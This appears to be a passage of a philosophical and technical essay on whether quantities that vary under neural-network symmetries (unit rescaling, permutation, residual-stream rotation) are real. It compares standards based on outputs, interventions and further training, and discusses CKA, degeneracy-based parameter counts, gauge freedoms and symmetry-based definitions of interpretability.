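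*Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, by Read and Møller-Nielsen, examines three accounts that tie symmetries to what observers can detect. In one, Jenann Ismael and Bas van Fraassen (2003) treat quantities that vary under a symmetry of the laws as redundant only if the symmetry preserves everything an observer can directly distinguish, such as colour and texture. In another, Shamik Dasgupta (2016) defines symmetries as preserving appearances, among other things. Quantities that vary under a symmetry are then undetectable by definition, and so, by Occam's razor, we should not believe in them.

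### Why a symmetry alone is not enough

Møller-Nielsen objects that a symmetry gives us a reason to look for a better theory but does not entitle us to deny that a quantity is real before we have that theory. In Newton's original theory, relative velocities are differences between absolute velocities, and absolute space provides the standard for acceleration. Someone who removes absolute velocity without a replacement can no longer explain what relative velocity and acceleration are.

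We can treat some symmetry-related situations as the same without a new theory. If everything in the universe were three metres to the left, the relations between objects would be the same, so we only have to give up the idea that a point of space has an identity apart from its relations. A change in absolute velocity is different, because the original theory assigns the particles different motions through space.

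Reordering the units of a network resembles the three-metre shift. The pattern of connections stays the same, and we only have to stop treating "unit 17" as a meaningful name. Rescaling changes the weights, so by Møller-Nielsen's standard we need a description that doesn't use their individual values. We have one for a single ReLU unit with positive weights, since 2 ReLU(x) contains only the product of the two weights. The query–key product does the same for an attention head. For whole deep networks, nobody has a complete list of the symmetries or a description free of them, so it would be premature to say that only their invariants are real.

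The inference also depends heavily on what counts as a symmetry. Read and Møller-Nielsen point out that if any map between a theory's solutions counts, symmetries can connect situations that look completely different. Dasgupta's definition avoids this, but the argument then amounts to advice against believing in undetectable things, and symmetry adds nothing to it. They also object to Ismael and van Fraassen's version, because two situations can look the same to an observer and still differ in ways an instrument could measure. Samuel Fletcher suggests that scientists should settle two questions together, what is observable and which symmetries matter, revising each answer in light of the other.

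Networks have the same problem. We have to decide what "everything that matters" includes before we can use algebra to work out which quantities vary, and we can't derive that decision from the algebra.

### Weights are not undetectable

The appeal to Occam's razor doesn't carry over to networks, because researchers can read every weight directly. David Baker makes a better argument for this case in a talk listed in PhilPhys' *Seven symmetry videos now available*. He argues that quantities that vary under a symmetry don't affect how the invariant ones evolve, and that including such idle quantities makes a theory worse.

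This is true of scale while a finished network is running, but false during training. Suppose the unit with product 2 receives the input 1 and the target output is 3. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, the product ab rises at the rate (a² + b²)(3 − ab). That is 5 for the weights 1 and 2, but 400.01 for 20 and 0.1, so the second version starts to learn 80 times as fast. (Rescaling to weights of 2 and 1 happens to preserve the rate, because this unit has just one weight on each side.)

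Scale therefore matters for explaining how the network will respond to fine-tuning, but not for explaining what the finished network does.

### What has to stay the same

There are at least three reasonable standards for treating two networks as the same mechanism. We could require only that they give the same output for every input. We could also require that each removal of a component or patch from another input has a counterpart in the other network with the same effect. Or we could require that they keep computing the same function if we train both further on the same data. The table applies these standards to five changes.

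| Change | Same outputs | Same responses to interventions | Same function during further gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotating the residual stream, with gains merged | Yes | Yes, if the interventions rotate too | Yes |
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Adding two components that cancel | Yes | No | No |
| Splitting a ReLU unit into two equal halves | Yes | No | Yes |

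For the last row, we split the unit with weights 1 and 2 into two units, each with an incoming weight of 0.71 and an outgoing weight of 1.41 (the original weights divided by √2). At the input 3, each half contributes 3, for a total of 6. Removing one half leaves 3, while removing the original unit leaves 0. But under gradient descent, each half's weights stay at 1/√2 of the original's, so the total contribution matches the original's at every step. Rescaling preserves responses to interventions but not training, so neither of the stricter standards includes the other.

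The standards also give different lists of real quantities. In the next table, a quantity is "real" under a standard if it stays the same under each of the five changes that meets that standard. An undiscovered symmetry could still shorten any of the lists.

| Quantity | Outputs | Outputs and interventions | Outputs and further gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms of a ReLU unit | Not real | Not real | Total squared norm real, if we count all copies together |
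| What a single ReLU unit responds to | Real only if the function requires that response | Real | Real, but not the number of copies |
| A direction in the residual stream | Angles real, coordinates not | Angles real, coordinates not | Angles real, coordinates not |
| Query–key product of a head, in fixed stream coordinates | Real only if the function requires the head | Real | Real |
| CKA score of a ReLU layer | Not real | Not real | Real |
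| A circuit | Not real | Real | Real, apart from the number of copies |

CKA passes only the last standard. Splitting a unit into equal halves doesn't change any dot product between inputs' activations, and this standard excludes rescaling, which does change them. One of the main arguments for CKA was that training depends on scale, which amounts to adopting this standard. Adopting it is reasonable for someone studying how networks learn, but the argument gives no reason to think that CKA describes how a finished network computes its output.

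Adam changes the last column because its steps depend on the coordinate axes. Rotating the residual stream no longer preserves further training, so individual coordinates count as real by this standard. Whether a coordinate is real would then depend on which optimizer someone plans to use next. Further training is therefore a strange standard for the mechanism of a finished network, though a sensible one for predicting the effects of fine-tuning.

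The intervention standard also requires choosing which interventions to allow. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues that a causal claim has to specify what may change and what must stay fixed. If we can set an activation to any value, not just zero or a value from another input, the one-unit network can produce the outputs that previously revealed the cancelling pair. Even under this standard, a network may contain dozens of circuits that reproduce its behaviour, and counting circuits as real doesn't tell us which of them is the explanation.

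### Reporting only invariants

Researchers who study neural networks have the same three options as physicists who study electromagnetism, where many settings of a mathematical quantity called the vector potential describe the same electromagnetic field. Physicists can report only the field, choose one potential by some rule, or use any potential and convert between them when necessary. Møller-Nielsen regards the field as real and the potential as a convenient shorthand (leaving aside a complication from quantum theory).

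Reporting only invariants is the safest option when the symmetries are known. A researcher can report a head's query–key product and leave out the separate matrices. But trained networks also have redundancies that depend on what they have learned, which Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to remove. They describe three sources:

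- the activations in a layer are linearly dependent;
- the gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent;
- several ReLU units are active on exactly the same inputs.

For an example of the last kind, suppose both numbers are positive in every training input to the network 3 ReLU(x₁) + 4 ReLU(x₂). The network 3 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₂) gives the same outputs on all of these inputs, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The first unit responds to x₁ in the first network and to x₁ + x₂ in the second, so behaviour on these data does not determine what single units respond to. The networks differ on some other inputs, such as (1, −2), where the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 0.

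To measure the redundancy, Bushnaq and colleagues define a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the original and altered networks on the training data. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose behavioural loss is below ε. The effective parameter count is

N(ε) = 2ε × d log V(ε)/dε.

If n weights each affect the loss quadratically, V grows as ε^(n/2) and the count is n. Weights that can vary freely add nothing to the count. For our unit with two weights, the settings with nearly the same output form a strip along the curve ab = 2, and the strip's width grows as √ε. The count is therefore 1, matching the single invariant product. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description free of all redundancy would need N(ε) parameters.

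The effective parameter count depends on ε, the largest difference in behaviour we choose to ignore. If the loss for a single weight w is 0.01w² + w⁴, the count is about 1/2 when ε is far above 0.0001 and about 1 when it is far below. Bushnaq and colleagues don't fix a value for ε, but suggest choosing one to suit the question, for example by using the variation between training seeds.

The count also depends on the training data, which is a more serious problem for safety research. The earlier unit computing ReLU(x − 5) was never active in training, so its outgoing weight adds nothing to the count. A description without that unit would be perfect on the training data but could be badly wrong for larger inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues want to remove noise that training had no reason to eliminate, but their method can't distinguish it from behaviour that the training data never triggered. The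 method would also merge the two units that cancel, so the resulting description couldn't explain why removing one of them changes the output.

The Interaction Basis is a practical method for finding new coordinates for each layer that do not depend on the redundancies from dependent activations or gradients. There is some evidence that a description in these coordinates has fewer interactions between its parts, which would make it easier to understand.

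### When redundant parameters are easier to interpret

Removing every redundancy can make a description harder to interpret. Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney (2025), in *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships*, studied models that predict a biological activity from a sequence such as DNA. They found that in many nontrivial models, and possibly in all, a parameter can represent the intrinsic effect of a given letter at a given position only if the model has redundant parameters.

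Suppose a model predicts activity from one position in a DNA sequence, using a constant plus one number for each of the letters A, C, G and T. Raising the constant by 1 and lowering all four numbers by 1 changes no prediction. We can remove this freedom by fixing the number for A at 0. But then the number for C is the effect of having C instead of A, not the effect of C, and A no longer has a number of its own. Keeping the redundancy lets us treat all four letters alike.

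The unembedding vectors of a language model have the same freedom. Setting one token's vector to zero would remove the redundancy, but every other vector would then be relative to that token. Subtracting the average vector treats all tokens equally. It keeps a vector for every token and requires the vectors to sum to zero.

### Choosing a standard representative

Subtracting the average is an example of the second policy, which is to agree on one point to use from each orbit. Cain recommends this whenever researchers use quantities that are not invariant, and discusses whitening as one such choice. Whitening transforms the activations so that all directions have equal variance and none are correlated. If two layers differ by an invertible linear map, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation, so the angles between activations are the same in both.

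This makes the angles reproducible but does not show that whitening is the right choice. For two layers of equal width, CKA after centring and whitening equals mean squared CCA. Choosing to whiten therefore means assuming that differences in variance do not matter, which defenders of CKA dispute.

Rules for choosing the weights have the same limitation. Suppose two ReLU units have incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weights of length 1 and 9, and two inputs produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, 0). Under a rule that sets the length of each unit's incoming weights to 1, the cosine similarity of these activations is 0.71. Under a rule that makes each unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal in length, the second unit's activations triple and the similarity falls to 0.32. Choosing the smallest weights also gives 0.32 here. Both rules remove the arbitrary scale but give different similarities,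 so a researcher who reports the similarity also needs to report the rule.

A rule can also be unstable. If we number units by the length of their weight vectors, two units with lengths 1.00 and 1.01 may swap numbers after one small training step, even though the network has barely changed.

### Letting descriptions vary

The third policy keeps ordinary weights and activations but specifies how each quantity changes when the description changes. For example, steering vectors and probes transform differently under an invertible map. Neither is invariant, but researchers can use both as long as they record the network, the layer and the kind of vector.

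Mistakes arise when only part of a system changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Galileo observed that nobody in a ship's cabin can tell whether the ship is at rest or moving smoothly without referring to something outside it. Similarly, an activation of 60 is normal inside the rescaled network, but copying it into the original network changes the output from 6 to 120.

Recent work on decomposing weights fits this policy better than the first. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced by Dan Braun and colleagues in 2025, writes a network's weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. Stochastic parameter decomposition, its successor from the same year, tests whether those few are enough by randomly removing some or all of the components it predicts an input does not need. Rescaling a unit multiplies its weights by fixed factors,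 so applying the same factors to every component gives a valid sum for the rescaled network. But if the measure of simplicity depends on the size of the weights, it may favour a different decomposition after rescaling.

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) takes the third policy further by letting the description vary within a single network. Javidnia groups a language model's activations into clusters of similar contexts, gives each cluster its own local features, and estimates maps between neighbouring clusters. Researchers usually look for one dictionary of features that explains a layer in every context.

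Each cluster's local axes are arbitrary, but some properties of the combined map around a loop of clusters don't depend on them. Suppose the maps between three clusters rotate a plane by 30, 40 and −50 degrees, so a full loop rotates it by 20 degrees. Turning the second cluster's axes by 15 degrees changes the first two rotations to 45 and 25 degrees, but the total is still 20. Because the total is not zero, no choice of local axes can make all three maps the identity. In more dimensions, changing the axes can change the matrix for the whole loop, but not its distance from the identity.

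Javidnia measured such loops in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and found similar results in Qwen and Gemma models. The loop measure removes the arbitrary choice of axes, but the rotations still depend on a chosen rule for matching directions between clusters, and Javidnia cautions that mismatches are relative to that rule.

### Defining interpretability by symmetry

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, give symmetry a larger role. They argue that existing definitions of interpretability provide no way to test for it, and propose four conditions:

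- Inference equivariance: a user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and applying the user's mental model gives the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
- Information invariance: the model keeps only the information that the task requires.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts mean the same as the user's.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

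These concern the relation between a model, a task and a user, and are not parameter symmetries. Inference equivariance, for instance, depends only on inputs and outputs, so if one network on an orbit satisfies it, they all do.

In the follow-up, *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) derive the conditions from explicit premises about the user, who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time. For example, if a change makes the user judge an object to be larger, the model's score for "size" must rise too. It can rise by any amount, so rescaling the score by a positive factor makes no difference. They report that language models built to meet their conditions perform as well as equivalent opaque ones. They also accept that other premises would give another theory of interpretability, just as other postulates give another geometry.

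Joshi and colleagues object that defining interpretability through symmetries does not explain how violating a symmetry would make a particular interpretability method fail. They add that it risks a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only where human concepts apply and miss other structure that affects the model's behaviour.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* partly answers the first objection by quantifying how badly a model violates each condition. It also partly answers the second by requiring the values of the user's concepts to determine the output. If a fruit classifier responds to the background of a photograph as well as to size and shape, changing the background will reveal a violation. But the violation shows only that something outside the user's vocabulary matters. Identifying it requires a method that does not start from that vocabulary, so the streetlight objection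 still applies to existing models, which nobody designed to meet these conditions.

### Whether reality depends on the question

A pragmatist would say there is no single list of real quantities. For example, someone pruning a network needs to know what removing a unit does, while someone fine-tuning it needs to know the scale of the weights. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend choosing practical test tasks and judging interpretability by how much it helps with them. Gauderis and colleagues likewise hold that the quality of an explanation depends on the goals and abilities of the person using it.

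Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would do equally well on the test but fail in real use. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that stopped working when the data changed. So a pragmatist who wants results to carry over to new situations still has to ask which explanations the evidence can distinguish.

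The researcher's question determines which differences matter, but the answer is not arbitrary, because the network determines what those differences are. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. The difference exists before anyone tests for it, but only a magnet reveals it. Similarly, someone who only runs a network cannot see a pair of cancelling units, but the pair is obvious to someone who removes one of them.

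Joshi and colleagues suggest that tasks may need different amounts of detail. Knowing a representation up to an invertible linear map and a shift may be enough for a linear classifier. Steering may require knowing a concept's subspace, but not particular axes within it. Editing a piece of knowledge may require knowing the individual elements. If so, two descriptions that differ by a rotation within a concept's subspace are equally good for steering, but at most one identifies the element that an editor needs to change.
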